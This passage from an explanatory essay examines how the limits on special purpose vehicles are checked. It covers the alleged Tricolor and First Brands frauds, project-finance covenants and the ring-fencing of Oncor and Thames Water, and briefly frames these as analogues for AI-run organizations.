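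Ayotte and Gaon see LTV Steel's dispute over its inventory as a case of this kind. Before its bankruptcy, LTV negotiated with Chase Manhattan and Abbey National, the main lenders to its two SPVs. When the talks broke down, LTV asked the court for the assets. The hotel chain Days Inn did reach a settlement with its SPV's trustee. It had sold its trademarks to the SPV along with its franchise fees, and a buyer for the bankrupt company insisted on having the trademarks.

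The model supports selling customer bills to an SPV but not a steel mill's inventory. Selling inventory also gives the SPV something to decide, because somebody has to set the price on the investors' behalf, and rules written years earlier could not set it well.

### Enron's 3%

Enron, the energy trading company that collapsed in 2001, created more than 3,000 off-balance-sheet SPVs, according to a count that Gorton and Souleles cite. They write that Enron borrowed more cheaply because investors could not see the debt. In their model, by contrast, investors know about the SPV and price its notes accordingly.

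An SPV that was too active to qualify under FAS 140 could still stay off its sponsor's books under what accountants called the 3% rule. Rosenblatt and Johnson explain that outside investors had to contribute equity worth at least 3% of the SPV's assets, bear the first losses and control the vehicle. For an SPV with $100 million of assets, $3 million was enough, and the sponsor could arrange the other $97 million. An outsider with so little at stake has limited reason to question the sponsor's plans.

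Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran partnerships that did business with the company, so the two sides barely even looked separate. The SEC later brought actions against him and other executives, including the former chief executive Jeff Skilling, that involved transactions under FAS 140 or its predecessor. A charter's statement that a vehicle is independent means little if the sponsor's own executive negotiates on the vehicle's behalf.

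After Enron, FASB replaced the 3% rule. A company then had to put an SPV on its balance sheet if it bore most of the vehicle's risks or received most of its rewards. But FASB exempted qualifying SPVs, which made qualifying status even more attractive in the years before the mortgage crisis.

### The conduits of 2007

The new test applied to **commercial paper conduits**, which are SPVs, usually sponsored by banks, that buy loans and unpaid customer bills. They fund these purchases by issuing commercial paper, corporate debt that typically matures within weeks or months. In August 2004, according to Gorton and Souleles, paper backed by such assets already made up more than half of the $1.3 trillion American commercial paper market.

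A conduit that holds three-year loans and sells 30-day paper has to find buyers for new paper every month. Its managers can obey every limit in the charter and still be unable to repay the old paper if nobody buys the new. Banks therefore often agreed to lend to their conduits if that happened. They considered the risk small until 2007, when buyers disappeared and the sponsor became, as Herz put it, "the only bank in town" for the conduit's assets. Unlike implicit recourse, this lending was a contractual duty, but it too returned to the bank a risk that had seemed to move elsewhere.

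The accounting test missed the danger because it relied on calculations of expected losses, which Herz said had not properly accounted for the risk of running out of buyers. Some institutions also sold "expected loss notes", designed to give an outside investor most of the losses that the formula measured. Herz wondered whether the buyers had taken on most of the real risk. White and Kroeker also pointed out that a bank generally had to redo the test only if the conduit's structure changed or the bank bought a larger stake in it. A commitment that looked safe could become a large loan without either happening.

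### Whom the limits bind

The limits on an SPV restrain the SPV, but they do much less to restrain the people whose judgment determines how its investors fare. In 2007, investors depended on the judgment of the servicers who rewrote the mortgages and the banks that had agreed to lend to their conduits. A charter that forbade the vehicle to make decisions did not restrict the servicers or the banks.

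The servicer's contract is a better model than the SPV's charter for a company that has to make decisions every day. A mortgage servicer had discretion, but its contract specified whose interests to serve and generally let it modify a loan when that preserved the most value for the bondholders. This limit is harder to enforce than a ban on activity. Anyone can see that a vehicle has started a prohibited business, but an investor can't judge whether a servicer was right to cut a borrower's interest rate without knowing what the borrower could have paid.

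## Who checks that the limits are kept

Investors who can't judge a servicer's decisions still need someone to check that the SPV keeps its promises. Several outsiders do examine it, but they do most of that work before the deal closes. Afterwards they rely heavily on reports from the servicer, which is often the sponsor. Contracts vary, but the usual arrangements are these:

| Checker | What it looks at, and when | Whose evidence it uses | Who pays it | What it can do about a breach |
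|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm | The charter, the contracts and the sale of the assets, at closing | The sponsor's account of the facts | Sponsor | Refuse to sign its opinion |
| Rating agency | The documents and likely losses at closing, then the pool's performance | The sponsor's data and lawyers, then the servicer's reports | Sponsor | Downgrade or withdraw the rating |
| Lender | The collateral, before each new advance | The borrower's reports, sometimes tested by an auditor | Borrower, through interest and fees | Stop lending, call a default, take the collateral |
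| Trustee | Whether the required reports arrive in the right form, and more after a default | The servicer's reports | SPV, before the noteholders | Notify investors and, after a default, enforce the contracts |
| Servicer | Borrowers' payments, every day | Its own records | SPV | Correct its own mistakes and report them |
| Auditor | A sample of records, once a year or when a lender asks | The company's records and bank statements | Usually the company it audits | Report the problem or resign |

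None of the six normally has the job of confirming, after the closing, that the SPV is keeping all of its limits.

### Before the money changes hands

Investors have the most leverage just before they pay, so this is when lawyers and rating agencies read all the documents. *Securitisation 2025*, a guide for lawyers (Bjerke, Reis and Kopel, 2025), lists the usual protections, including a ban on employees and an independent director who owes duties to the SPV and not to its owner. A reader can confirm on the closing day that the documents contain these protections, but rereading the charter two years later won't show whether the SPV has hired anyone.

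S&P Global Ratings notes that "insolvency-remote" is not a legal term and that lawyers generally give no opinion on whether an SPV is insolvency-remote. S&P relies partly on their narrower opinions on true sale and nonconsolidation, and forms its own view of the rest. Those opinions assume that the sponsor's account of the facts is true, so a sponsor's lie can reach investors with what appears to be the backing of both the law firm and S&P.

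### A servicer's reports on itself

The SEC's Regulation AB requires a public report on each registered securitization after every payment date. The report must give the cash collected, late payments, losses and any material breach of the deal's covenants. Once a year, the servicer must also assess its own work against a list of criteria, and an independent accounting firm must report on that assessment.

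Several of the criteria resemble separateness covenants. The servicer should put borrowers' payments into the right account within two business days, keep each deal's accounts separate and reconcile them with bank statements. But the assessment covers all of a servicer's deals of the same type together, so the accountants may never test a particular SPV. The criteria cover the handling of money and loans, but not whether an SPV's manager has signed a guarantee for an affiliate.

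Many SPVs fall outside these rules. According to *Lighting the match*, an analysis by two finance lawyers (Cioffi and Zatserkovniy, 2026), sponsors of subprime car loan deals typically sell their notes privately to large institutions. Contracts in private deals usually require monthly servicer reports too, but investors get only the checks they negotiate.

### What a trustee has to look for

An American bond trustee has a narrow job until the borrower defaults, despite a title that suggests a guardian. Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which governs many publicly sold bonds, the contract can limit the trustee's pre-default duties to those listed. A trustee acting in good faith can rely on certificates in the right form. After a default, the trustee must act as a prudent person would. Private deals often copy these terms.

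The Second Circuit applied this division in *Elliott Associates v. J. Henry Schroder Bank & Trust* (1988). A bondholder complained that the trustee had waived a notice period, which helped the borrower redeem its bonds without making another interest payment. The court held that before a default, the trustee owed bondholders only the duties in the contract and a duty to avoid conflicts of interest.

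Investors in failed mortgage trusts later accused trustees of ignoring bad loans. In *Retirement Board v. Bank of New York Mellon* (2014), the Second Circuit made these cases expensive by requiring investors to prove a trustee's failures loan by loan and trust by trust. In *Commerce Bank v. Bank of New York Mellon* (2016), a New York appeals court held that the trustee had no duty to look for breaches before a formal default.

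Under these rulings, the trustee's duty to act prudently begins with a default. The trustee usually learns of a default from the servicer, so a servicer that hides a breach also keeps that duty from starting. Trustees can fairly reply that nobody pays them to investigate. At a hypothetical but realistic fee of 0.01% a year, a trustee would earn $9,000 a year from the $90 million of car loan notes in the earlier example, enough to pay for a few days of an accountant's time.

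### Ratings after the closing

Rating agencies continue to monitor a deal after rating it, which they call surveillance. An analyst compares the defaults in the servicer's reports with the agency's original forecast and proposes a new rating if they diverge. This can reveal that drivers have stopped paying, provided the servicer reports it. It is much less likely to reveal that the sponsor has pledged the same loans twice. S&P states in the standard notice on its reports that it does not audit the information it receives.

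The sponsor usually pays for the rating and chooses which agency will rate its next deal, so an agency that is quick to downgrade may lose business. But agencies also need investors to trust their ratings, which discourages leniency. In July 2008, after examining Moody's, S&P and Fitch, the SEC's staff reported that the agencies appeared to have monitored existing ratings less thoroughly than they had prepared the initial ones, partly because they lacked staff. An agency earns most of its fee when it first rates a deal, so it has an incentive to spend less on monitoring.

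### Tricolor

Tricolor's banks received far more information than a typical noteholder. JPMorgan Chase, Barclays and Fifth Third were its **warehouse lenders**, which means their short-term loans funded Tricolor's car loans until it could securitize them. According to *Colorblind?*, an analysis from the law firm Hogan Lovells, the noteholders' complaint describes the banks receiving "borrowing base" reports several times a month, which listed the collateral that determined how much Tricolor could borrow. The banks also received monthly servicer reports, and the data identified each car by its vehicle identification number.

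A lender can read such a report carefully and still miss a double pledge. Suppose Tricolor lists the same $17,000 car loan in its reports to two banks. The loan is real and the driver is paying, so each list looks correct. Someone would have to compare the lists for repeated vehicle numbers to find the duplicate, and competing banks don't normally share their borrowers' data.

These banks may have had a better chance than most, because their affiliates also underwrote Tricolor's notes. In principle, a bank could have compared the loans in its warehouse with those its affiliate was helping to sell to the trusts. The noteholders alleged that a diligent review would have exposed the fraud. The banks replied that Tricolor had deceived them too, according to Law360's *One William Street Capital Master Fund Ltd. et al v. JPMorgan Chase*.

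#### Two audits

The complaint describes two warnings from auditors. In 2022, an audit found that Tricolor lacked the controls to ensure its loan data was accurate. In 2024, Tricolor allegedly obstructed another audit, preventing the auditor from completing several tests, including the one for double pledging. The auditor still found that Tricolor had listed badly overdue loans as eligible collateral. It also found that a material portion of customers' payments had gone into the accounts of the wrong credit facilities, the kind of mixing that separateness covenants forbid. The auditor recommended further investigation, but the noteholders say the banks did not carry it out.

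If these allegations are true, the audits worked fairly well. An auditor who cannot finish a test for double pledging has learned something important. But an auditor can only report, and the banks that could have stopped lending had reason to wait, because they were earning fees and expected new securitizations to repay the loans they had made.

#### How lenders found out

Prosecutors allege that by August 2025 Tricolor had pledged about $2.2 billion of collateral but had only $1.4 billion (*CEO, CFO, COO Charged In Connection With Billion-Dollar Collapse Of Tricolor Auto*, U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2025). The bankruptcy trustee's figure of $683 million is lower because it covers only the loans sold to the trusts. No court has ruled on either figure.

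Lenders confronted Tricolor that summer about discrepancies in its data. In a recorded call on August 17, according to prosecutors, the founder, Daniel Chu, proposed blaming the discrepancies on fictitious policies for deferring payments. He worried about what would happen if "they sent an auditor and they said, pull this up on your screen". His worry suggests that the executives could control what written reports showed, but not what an auditor would see in the live system.

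The explanations failed, the lenders cut off funding, and Tricolor filed for bankruptcy on September 10. It owed its largest lenders more than $900 million. DailyDAC's *DOJ Revives Rare ‘Financial Kingpin’ Statute in Expanded Prosecution of Tricolor Founder* reported that JPMorgan wrote off $170 million and that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, admitted the bank had made mistakes.

#### Where the Tricolor cases stand

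Tricolor's chief financial officer, Jerome Kollar, and a finance executive, Ameryn Seibold, pleaded guilty to fraud in December 2025. The chief operating officer, David Goodgame, pleaded guilty in June 2026. All three agreed to cooperate with prosecutors. Chu has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers argue that Kollar and Seibold are unreliable witnesses because they also admitted destroying records. Chu's lawyer called the SEC's later civil case a "rehash" of earlier allegations and said many of them were inaccurate, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Sues Former Executives of Collapsed Auto Lender Tricolor* (2026).

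Judge Kevin Castel set Chu's trial for October 19, 2026, but asked the lawyers to keep February 1, 2027 free in case he postponed it. Law360 reported in *Tricolor Founder Can't Ax 'Infrequently Charged' Lead Count* that Chu later failed to have the most serious charge dismissed. No verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the noteholders' lawsuit against the banks in June 2026 and said he would explain why later. Stempel's *JPMorgan, Barclays, Fifth Third defeat lawsuit over missed 'red flags' at Tricolor* reports that there were 36 plaintiffs with more than $270 million of notes. They alleged fraud and also tried to recover the money that the trusts had paid for the loans. That money had passed through the warehouse SPVs to the banks. The banks answered that they had merely accepted repayment of a debt. According to Cioffi and Zatserkovniy,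 they also argued that a bankruptcy-remote vehicle that just passes payments along cannot logically become insolvent.

The role of the other checkers is still unresolved. Bush reports in *Judge dismisses Tricolor noteholders’ case against JPMorgan, Barclays, Fifth Third* that a separate case against the trust bank Wilmington Trust and the servicer Vervent moved to another court.

### First Brands

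First Brands, the car parts maker whose SPV managers are in dispute, filed for bankruptcy later the same month. Its three inventory SPVs had credit lines totaling only $205 million. ElevenFlo, a trade publication, puts the group's debt at about $6.1 billion on its balance sheet and $2.3 billion off it.

Prosecutors describe one off-balance-sheet arrangement in *First Brands Executives Charged With Multibillion-Dollar Fraud* (2026), also from the U.S. Attorney's Office. The founder, Patrick James, wholly owned several companies that were nominally separate from First Brands and had no independent business. At least three lenders gave these companies loans to buy inventory from First Brands. The companies then pledged that inventory to the lenders as free of other claims. Prosecutors allege that First Brands had already pledged the same inventory to its senior lenders and still listed it on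 its own balance sheet.

They also allege that James disguised loan proceeds as customer payments by routing them through a collections company outside the group, then through First Brands' subsidiaries and finally into its main operating account. Bank accounts are among the easiest things for an outsider to check, but a genuine statement proves only that money arrived. To learn that the money was a loan, an auditor would have had to trace it through companies that First Brands did not own.

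Lenders asked about off-balance-sheet financing through SPVs, and in July 2025 James allegedly told an executive to answer that First Brands had none, according to Global Trade Review's *US prosecutors file criminal charges against First Brands founder*.

#### Invoices that did not match

First Brands also raised money by selling customers' unpaid invoices to finance companies. Prosecutors allege that it invented some invoices, inflated others and sold some more than once. Marc Kirschner, an expert witness hired by First Brands' lawyers, said in a declaration that one buyer, Katsumi, discovered in 2023 that invoices did not match what it had bought. He said that Katsumi told First Brands about the discrepancies, tried to resell what it had bought and kept financing the company for two more years. Katsumi was owed more than $1.7 billion when First Brands failed.

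Katsumi did not comment to Global Trade Review. Judge Lopez did not rule on Kirschner's claims, and he noted the objection that First Brands had given Kirschner selected fragments of the evidence. If the claims are right, a buyer checked the invoices, found the problem and kept paying. Raising the alarm early might have caused the collapse that Katsumi feared, and waiting left time to get some money out.

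The alleged fraud ended in 2025, when First Brands tried to refinance its debt or sell itself and could not supply the financial details that new lenders and buyers wanted. People who have not yet invested can walk away from unsatisfactory answers without losing anything. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it reported $12 million in cash and more than $9 billion in liabilities.

#### Where the First Brands cases stand

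One former executive, Peter Andrew Brumbergs, has pleaded guilty. He admitted in court to falsifying financial statements, inflating invoices and double-pledging collateral, as Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Executive Brumbergs Detailed Fraud in Guilty Plea* (2026) reported. These admissions are stronger evidence than the indictment, though they don't establish what anyone else knew.

James and his brother Edward have pleaded not guilty. A judge scheduled their trial for July 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Brands Founder James Pleads Not Guilty to Fraud* (2026). Their lawyers asked for a delay, saying they had received 7 million pages of evidence and were still waiting for more, according to Trucks, Parts, Service's *Former First Brands executives push for delay in criminal trial*. As with Chu, no verdict appears to have been reported by early December.

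Judge Lopez approved an independent examiner to investigate First Brands, according to Octus' *Court Approves UST Examiner Appointment in First Brands Cases*. After he rejected the company's payout plan in August, a bankruptcy trustee took over responsibility for any lawsuits. Even the $1.1 billion rescue loan, which ranked first for repayment, had been quoted at about 16 cents on the dollar, according to Claims Journal's *First Brands Bankruptcy-Payout Plan Rejected by Federal Judge* (2026).

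### Keeping the rules and losing the money

A vehicle can keep every limit in its charter and still own bad loans, so better checking would not have saved many of the investors who lost money on mortgage SPVs in 2008. Suppose an SPV buys $500 million of mortgages and issues $475 million of notes, leaving a $25 million cushion. House prices fall, a quarter of the borrowers default, and the servicer recovers half of what they owed. Ignoring interest, the pool loses $62.5 million and the noteholders lose $37.5 million, even though the SPV bought only mortgages, borrowed nothing extra and kept its own bank account.

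In mortgage deals, sponsors typically made detailed promises about each loan, for instance that the borrower's information was accurate. If a promise proved false, the sponsor had to fix the problem, replace the loan or buy it back. Cioffi and Zatserkovniy write that lawsuits after the crisis recovered billions of dollars. Some of the losses in the crisis involved promises that the sponsor had broken while the SPV stayed within its charter.

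Subprime car loan deals contain fewer promises about each loan, partly because the loans are small and short. Investors rely on extra loans and reserves to absorb losses. These are sized to cover expected defaults, so they give little protection if almost a third of the loans are fictitious or already pledged to someone else.

Tricolor's trusts may have kept to their purpose clauses. They existed to buy car loans and issue notes, and they did both. The fraud that prosecutors describe took place at the company that supplied the loans. A checker could have correctly confirmed that each trust kept to its purpose, and the noteholders would still have lost their money.

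### Are breaches rare because they are costly?

Defenders of SPVs can reply that constant checking is unnecessary because a breach can trigger a default, make a guarantor liable for the whole loan and shut the sponsor out of the market. Very few deals end in known fraud. Tricolor's alleged gap is $800 million, a tiny amount by comparison with the roughly $4.24 trillion of new American securitizations in 2020 that Schwarcz cites in a 2023 article in the American Bankruptcy Law Journal.

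The reply is plausible for a healthy sponsor, but deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught as well as the penalty. Leaving conscience aside, a sponsor gains from a breach if

*G* > *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of detection and *L* is what the sponsor loses if someone finds out. Suppose a breach brings in $5 million and detection would cost the sponsor $60 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $6 million and the breach isn't worth it. With a 5% chance, the expected penalty is $3 million and it is.

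Now suppose the sponsor is failing and has only $20 million left to lose. Even with a 10% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2 million. Financial penalties therefore deter least when the sponsor is close to bankruptcy, which is when the SPV's investors most need its limits to hold. The threat of prison does not depend on how much money an executive has left, but the alleged frauds at Tricolor and First Brands each ran from about 2018 to 2025 despite it.

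Court cases can't show how common breaches are, because they come mostly from deals that failed, and a lender who finds a breach in a healthy deal may waive it privately. The best evidence would be surprise audits of SPVs chosen at random, including those whose sponsors are doing well. The auditors would trace payments, compare loan lists across lenders, and record how long each breach had lasted and whether anyone had noticed it. If the risk of being caught and penalized keeps breaches rare, the audits should find few, and fewer still where inspections are more frequent or penalties heavier.

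Two teams auditing the same SPVs independently could also estimate how many breaches both had missed. If one team finds 20 breaches, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the likely total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. The teams found 25 between them, so both missed about five. The estimate would be too low if some breaches are hard for anyone to find, such as a well-hidden double pledge.

Regulation AB already requires annual reports to disclose material failures to meet the servicing criteria. Researchers could compare those disclosures with what bankruptcy trustees later found at the same servicers. This would show how often servicers admit a problem before they fail, but only for registered deals.

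## Single-purpose companies that do make decisions

A mortgage servicer decides what to do about late payers and little else. A company that runs a power plant has to decide when to shut down for repairs, whom to hire, where to buy fuel and what to do in a storm, so it is a closer comparison for an AI-run organization than a trust that holds car loans.

Two kinds of company have a narrow purpose but still make decisions. A **project company**, the borrower in project finance, builds and runs a single asset such as a power plant or a toll road. A **ring-fenced utility** is an operating company that a regulator has placed under limits like an SPV's to protect it from its owner.

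### The limited-purpose entity

The company ENA Sur runs a 19.8-kilometer toll road between downtown Panama City and the airport. S&P Global Ratings' *ENA Master Trust* (2022) describes ENA Sur's owner, which has $400 million of notes due in 2048, as a "limited purpose entity". This is the agency's term for an SPV that builds or operates something.

The requirements in S&P Global Ratings' *General Project Finance Rating Methodology* (2022) overlap heavily with the seven characteristics the agency looks for in a securitization, such as a narrow purpose and security over the assets. If nothing stops the parent from putting the project company into bankruptcy for the parent's own convenience, the project's rating generally cannot exceed the parent's.

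Other requirements exist because the company has work to do. It should have enough employees and pay them itself. It should carry insurance against accidents and business interruptions, and it may borrow for day-to-day needs. Its assets are normally a fixed set with a limited economic life, so it cannot keep adding new ventures.

Under an earlier version, S&P Global Ratings' *Project Finance Transaction Structure Methodology* (2014), analysts assumed that managers with some choice over how to use cash would use it to benefit the parent. If the documents permitted an expansion, analysts could assume in the pessimistic forecast that it would happen on the earliest permitted date, with all the debt it required. They therefore did not have to guess whether the managers were trustworthy.

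### Who gets paid first

A project company's revenue passes through a **waterfall**, a fixed order of payments. S&P's usual order is running costs, taxes, the fees of the trustee and the bank that holds the accounts, senior debt, reserves, and finally the owner. Under its 2014 criteria, if no trustee controlled the cash, S&P could cap the project's rating at that of whoever controlled it.

Here is the waterfall for an invented toll road, in an ordinary year and in a year when traffic falls by a fifth:

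| $ million | Ordinary year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Tolls | 50 | 40 |
| Operation and maintenance | −16 | −16 |
| Taxes | −2 | −2 |
| Trustee and account bank | −1 | −1 |
| Interest and principal | −22 | −22 |
| Left over | 9 | −1 |

In an ordinary year, the road has $31 million available to cover $22 million of debt payments, a ratio of 1.41. S&P bases much of its rating on the lowest such ratio it forecasts before the debt is repaid. For a project with fairly low business risk, a lowest ratio of at least 1.40 points to a starting assessment in the "a" category. If traffic fell by a tenth, the ratio would drop to 1.18, near the bottom of the range for "bbb".

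In the bad year, the missing $1 million comes from a reserve. The 2014 criteria typically called for a reserve covering six months of debt payments, or $11 million here. For a rating of "bbb-" or better, the company had to refill the reserve before paying its owner anything.

One weakness of the waterfall is that anything the manager counts as an operating cost is paid before the lenders. Operating costs come first because a road that nobody repairs will eventually stop earning tolls. But suppose the manager hires the owner's construction firm and overpays it by $5 million a year. The surplus falls from $9 million to $4 million, even though the payments still follow the right order. S&P marks a project down by two notches if its documents let disguised profits reach the owner before the lenders are paid, but someone still has to notice that the price is too high.

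The manager can also spend too little. Delaying a $12 million resurfacing job increases this year's surplus, and the owner may have withdrawn the money by the time potholes appear.

### Budgets, engineers and step-in rights

Lenders address both problems by reviewing the budget. In a sample clause from Law Insider's *Common use of Operating Budget Clause in Contracts*, a power project's yearly budget takes effect only when the lenders' agent approves it. The agent must act reasonably and consult the **independent engineer**, a technical adviser who can judge whether the planned repairs are adequate and fairly priced. The company must state its main assumptions in a form the engineer has approved.

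The clause also protects the company. The budget counts as approved if the agent does not respond within 30 days, and the agent never has a say over the cost of the company's gas purchase contracts. The lenders control the overall plan and leave much of the daily business to the managers.

BKV's *Credit Agreement* (2023) has a similar design. It covers a loan of up to $560 million to the owner of two Texas power plants. The annual budget needs approval, and revenue goes into an account and is paid out in a set order. Any cash left after the first six steps goes toward repaying the loan early.

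The agreement also puts significant new contracts in a separate class. A routine contract stays out of that class only if, among other conditions, it commits the company to spend less than $5 million in a year and all such contracts together commit it to less than $10 million. Emergency contracts, such as those needed to keep a plant running or prevent an imminent threat to life, do not count toward these limits. A company that operates machinery needs this exception, but the exception also gives the manager a reason to describe a problem as an emergency.

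Lenders have more control when something goes wrong during construction. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher, the finance documents give the lenders and their engineer "the final say" over any plan to fix a late or underperforming project.

If the company defaults, lenders may use **step-in rights**, which let them take over its position under important contracts and keep the project operating. S&P will not treat a company as a limited-purpose entity if another lender's claim on an asset, such as the power plant, would prevent the project's lenders from stepping in. The 2014 criteria also required a competent person, such as a technical expert who knew the project, to decide on the remedy, and did not accept a trustee in that role.

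Step-in rights are useful only if somebody else can do the job. BKV's agreement includes a list of approved replacement operators. S&P asks whether other firms have similar skills, whether the contract pays enough to attract them, and whether permits can be transferred without delay. It usually finds enough candidates to operate and maintain a project, but it treats a supplier with very specialized skills as irreplaceable if finding another would take too long. It may also assess a project less favorably if the technology is unproven or the operator has little experience with it.

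### The case for ring-fencing a utility

Unlike lenders to a power plant, households that depend on a local electricity grid cannot negotiate these protections for themselves, so a regulator may do it for them.

American utilities usually belong to holding companies. As Schwarcz explains in his 2023 article, the parent is not necessarily regulated as a utility, which helps the group raise money on better terms. But holding companies increasingly bought riskier businesses, and more of them went bankrupt, which threatened the utilities they owned. A ring fence is meant to let the utility keep operating on its own if its affiliates fail, stop them from taking advantage of it, and limit the risks it takes itself.

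Schwarcz considers two objections to bankruptcy-remote structures. Bankruptcy law aims to treat creditors equally and to rehabilitate failing companies, but these structures can put some assets beyond the reach of a failed sponsor and its other creditors. He replies that the law already lets creditors agree on who ranks first, and that a sponsor receives a fair price for assets it sells to an SPV.

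The point about price works for securitization but not for utilities, because nobody pays the parent when a regulator ring-fences a utility. A better answer there is that the parent still owns the utility's shares. The parent's creditors cannot seize the power lines, but they can benefit from a sale of the utility.

He also weighs the costs to outsiders, including the encouragement to take risks, and argues that the contracting parties are poor judges of these costs because they stand to gain. He does not decide whether the benefits of securitization exceed its costs. In his summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, however, he concludes that the social benefits should exceed the costs when ring-fencing protects critical utilities and when project finance is used for infrastructure such as power plants and toll roads.

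That seems right for a utility whose failure would leave a city without power, but ring-fencing does not remove the owner's incentive to take risks. The owner may borrow more freely if it knows a regulator has protected the power supply.

Portland General Electric, an Oregon utility, was an early success for ring-fencing. When Enron acquired it in 1997, the state's regulator made a bankruptcy-remote structure a condition of the merger. The utility stayed out of bankruptcy when Enron later went bankrupt. Schwarcz credits the ring fence for this and cites reports from Utah and Maryland that recommended copying it.

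### Oncor

Oncor is better documented because its regulator published the terms. Oncor owns the power lines that serve more than 3 million homes and businesses in North and West Texas. In October 2007, investors including the private equity firms KKR and TPG completed a buyout of its parent, TXU, which became Energy Future Holdings.

The state regulator approved the deal on terms that Oncor and the buyers had negotiated with its staff, cities, large customers and others. Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order on Rehearing*, signed in April 2008, contains about 50 commitments. The main ones were:

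| Subject | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Transmit and distribute electricity, plus related or incidental activities |
| Board | At least nine directors, most of them independent of the parent and its main investors |
| Debt | A ceiling set by the regulator, then 60% debt to 40% equity, and no debt for the buyout |
| Dividends | Generally no more than Oncor's net income through 2012 |
| Dealings with the group | No loans in either direction, no shared credit lines, no pledging of Oncor's assets |
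| Identity | Its own name, logo, books and bank accounts |
| Investment | At least $3.6 billion from 2008 through 2012 |
| Service | Standards for power cuts, street light repairs and answering customers' calls |
| Reporting | Earnings reports every quarter for five years, and a compliance report every year |

A securitization lawyer would recognize most of the table, but not the commitments on investment and service. An SPV that holds car loans endangers its investors mainly by doing things it shouldn't, but a utility can also harm its customers by doing too little, for instance by paying dividends instead of replacing old poles. The regulator therefore had to specify some of what Oncor must do.

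These positive duties were harder to make binding. Oncor could invest less if conditions outside its control, such as a weak economy, justified it. Total penalties for poor service could not exceed $5 million a year, while the investment commitment averaged $720 million a year. Penalties that small would have done little to deter a company that wanted to save money on maintenance.

The regulator had also decided that it could enforce only commitments directly related to the utility. Its order did not limit the parent's borrowing.

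#### The parent's bankruptcy

Energy Future and most of its subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy in April 2014. Oncor reported that the ring-fenced companies were not part of the case, although the automatic stay limited the legal action they could take against the bankrupt group. The Texas Tribune (2015) judged that the ring-fence had worked and kept Oncor financially healthy while its parent went bankrupt. It noted that Oncor had separate leadership and that an outside investor owned 20% of the company.

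Oncor also had the advantage of being a monopoly, and a second Texas Tribune (2015) article called it the only part of the group that consistently made money. But profits alone don't keep a subsidiary out of its parent's bankruptcy. General Growth's malls were profitable too, and their parent took them into bankruptcy after replacing the independent managers on many of their boards. By contrast, the Texas commitments barred Energy Future's board from overruling Oncor's board on appointing or removing directors.

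The parent's stake of roughly 80% was still an asset in the bankruptcy, and selling it required the regulator's approval. This took years:

- In December 2015, a bankruptcy judge approved a plan that would hand Oncor to a group led by the Dallas oilman Ray Hunt, in a deal valued at about $18 billion. TCAP's *Texas commission approves Oncor REIT structure* reported that the regulator's order the following March would split Oncor into two companies, one of them a real estate investment trust. The deal never closed.
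- In 2017, the regulator refused to let NextEra Energy buy Oncor. Public Utility Commission of Texas' *Order* found that the purchase was not in the public interest.
- In 2018, it approved a $9.45 billion bid from Sempra Energy, which TXF News' *Energy Future Holdings bankruptcy saga winding up* called the last major step in the case.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas credited the "robust ring fence" with keeping Oncor out of the bankruptcy when it approved Sempra's bid. The commission was judging its own work, but the outcome supports its conclusion. The fence had been designed for the previous owner and had to be renegotiated for Sempra, and the commission required new commitments before it would find the sale in the public interest.

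### Thames Water

Thames Water, Britain's largest water company, is a harder case. Its license from Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, also contains ring-fencing rules. In 2024, a parent company, Kemble Water Finance, defaulted on its debt. The ring-fencing worked to the extent that Thames kept supplying water and Kemble's default did not make it insolvent.

Other limits did not stop Thames from declining. The license requires an investment-grade credit rating, which Thames lost in July 2024. Like the Cherryland Mall's promise to stay solvent, this rule requires a result that a company cannot guarantee. Ofwat also restricts dividends. In 2025 it fined Thames £122.7 million, including £18.2 million over dividends, but Thames had already paid those dividends.

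Separating a company from its owner's debts does not help it repay its own, and Thames Water's own debt was the larger problem. According to EconoTimes' *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan* (2026), that debt had risen from £18.52 billion to £19.81 billion by the end of September 2026. The company's half-year profit before tax fell from £414 million to £156 million.

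A group of senior creditors called London & Valley Water now wants to take over Thames Water. Reuters' *Thames Water's creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026) reported that the group had offered £3.5 billion of equity and would write off £6.4 billion, about 40% of the company's "Class A" debt. The government would receive a golden share, which the creditors say would let it enforce the new owners' promises. The offer also includes more than £6.5 billion of new debt. If Thames borrowed £6.5 billion and repaid nothing, it would owe about £19.9 billion, roughly what it owes today.

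The lenders' plan for Thames Water sets aside £1.47 billion for possible performance fines, according to EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization* (2026). The reserve protects investors if service stays poor, but it also means they have already budgeted for the fines meant to improve it.

Thames's board has recommended the plan, but the plan is not binding and Ofwat had not decided on it by December 2 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). To gain time, Thames has agreed with creditors holding more than £12 billion of its secured debt to postpone its 2027 repayments to March 2028. The court hearing on that extension is scheduled for January 13, 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*). If the rescue fails, the government may take temporary control.

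Oncor's debt ceiling and investment commitment probably helped, but comparing two companies in different countries and industries cannot prove that they caused the different outcomes. Oncor's business was also healthy when its parent failed, unlike Thames's.

### What supervision costs

The drafters of a passive SPV can settle most of its limits before the deal closes. A company with discretion also needs people to keep making judgments about it. The lenders' agent and the engineer do this for a project company by reviewing a new budget every year. A permanent regulator does it for a utility, with the power to set prices, punish poor service and refuse a new owner.

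Supervision of this kind is slow. Oncor and its buyers applied to the Texas regulator on April 25, 2007, and the regulator issued its final order on April 24, 2008, six months after the buyout closed. Oncor then spent almost four years under a bankrupt parent while the regulator considered three buyers. The company or its customers also usually pay for the engineers, lawyers and officials.

The supervisors also have their own interests. Suppose the toll road company could add a lane that would probably raise the owner's surplus by $6 million a year but might leave the company short of cash if traffic fell. The lenders would bear part of the loss and get none of the gain, because their interest payments are fixed. They have good reason to refuse, even if drivers would benefit. A regulator might approve the lane but hold tolls so low that the company could not maintain it.

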